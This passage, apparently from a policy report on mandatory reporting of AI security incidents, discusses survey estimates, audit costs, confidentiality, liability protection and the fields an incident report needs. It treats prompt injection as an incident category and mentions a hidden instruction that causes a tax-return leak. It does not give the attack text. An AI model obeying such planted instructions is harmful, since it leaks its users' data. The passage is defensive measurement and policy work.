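If 54% answer "yes", about 8% had an incident. This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 firms, the 95% interval would be roughly 2% to 14%, compared with 6% to 10% if every firm answered a direct question truthfully.

A survey misses attacks that the respondents never noticed. Searching the logs at even 50 of the surveyed firms would give some idea of how many such attacks there were.

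### Cost, secrecy and liability

Companies have reasonable objections to mandatory reporting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, argued that New York's proposed cybersecurity reporting rules had unworkable triggers and would lead firms to report too much. Too many trivial reports would cost companies money and make the serious ones harder to find. The Chamber wanted a threshold based on how much an incident mattered. That would help a regulator with a small staff, but would also exclude most near misses.

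Sampling would keep costs lower, since most firms would have to do nothing. If an audit took five days at £600 a day, 500 audits would cost £1.5 million. That is too much for a volunteer project but modest for a government or for insurers who want to know the risks they cover.

Confidentiality is harder to settle. Bieringer and colleagues noted that details of a model may be a company's intellectual property, and the accountants owe their clients secrecy. Yet if only the government sees the reports, nobody else can check how it classified them. An independent body could hold the full reports and release a version without names or exact dates, as NASA does with pilots' reports. Even this version might identify the victim in a category with only two or three incidents, so the body would have to merge small categories.

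The Chamber also complained that New York wanted disclosure without offering legal protection to firms that complied with its rules. Too much protection, however, could let a careless vendor escape a lawsuit by reporting a breach. The aviation rule is a sensible compromise. It limits how the regulator can use the report, but doesn't prevent action based on evidence from other sources.

Attackers can also learn from published reports. Wei and Heim accepted that sharing details of security flaws carries risks that sharing ordinary safety hazards does not. Software vendors usually deal with this by delaying publication until a repair is ready. Delay is less effective for prompt injection, which has no complete repair. But an analyst can count an incident for a ranking from its category, date and outcome, so the exact wording of the attack can go only to the vendors who have to defend against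 it.

### What a report needs to contain

An official report can meet the legal requirements and still be nearly useless for ranking vulnerabilities. According to IRMI, New York's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California asks for the same four items. An analyst would need at least the fields below, each allowing "unknown" as an answer.

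| Field | What it allows an analyst to do |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier, with any related CVE or database numbers | Remove duplicates and see which sources overlap |
| Separate dates for the event, its discovery, the report and its publication | Correct for reporting delay |
| Whether it was a flaw, a demonstration, a near miss or an attack, and whether a real party suffered harm | Count similar things together |
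| The cause and the consequence, in separate fields, with the evidence for each | Rank by either one and measure classification errors |
| The application, model version, tools and permissions | Identify which other systems were exposed |
| The number of users or requests in the period | Calculate a rate |
| Which defences were present and what each one did | Test the defence effect |
| The number of people or organisations affected, and the loss | Avoid treating one victim and a thousand as equal |
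| Who found the event, how, and whether the law required a report | Estimate reporting probabilities by route |
| For a random sample, the chance of selection | Weight the event correctly |

An "unknown" option matters most for the question about cause. Without it, the accountants would probably tick "data leak", because they could see that a tax return had leaked but not why. If they could tick "unknown" instead, an investigator who found the hidden instruction a month later could change the answer to "prompt injection". The database should keep both answers and the date of the change.
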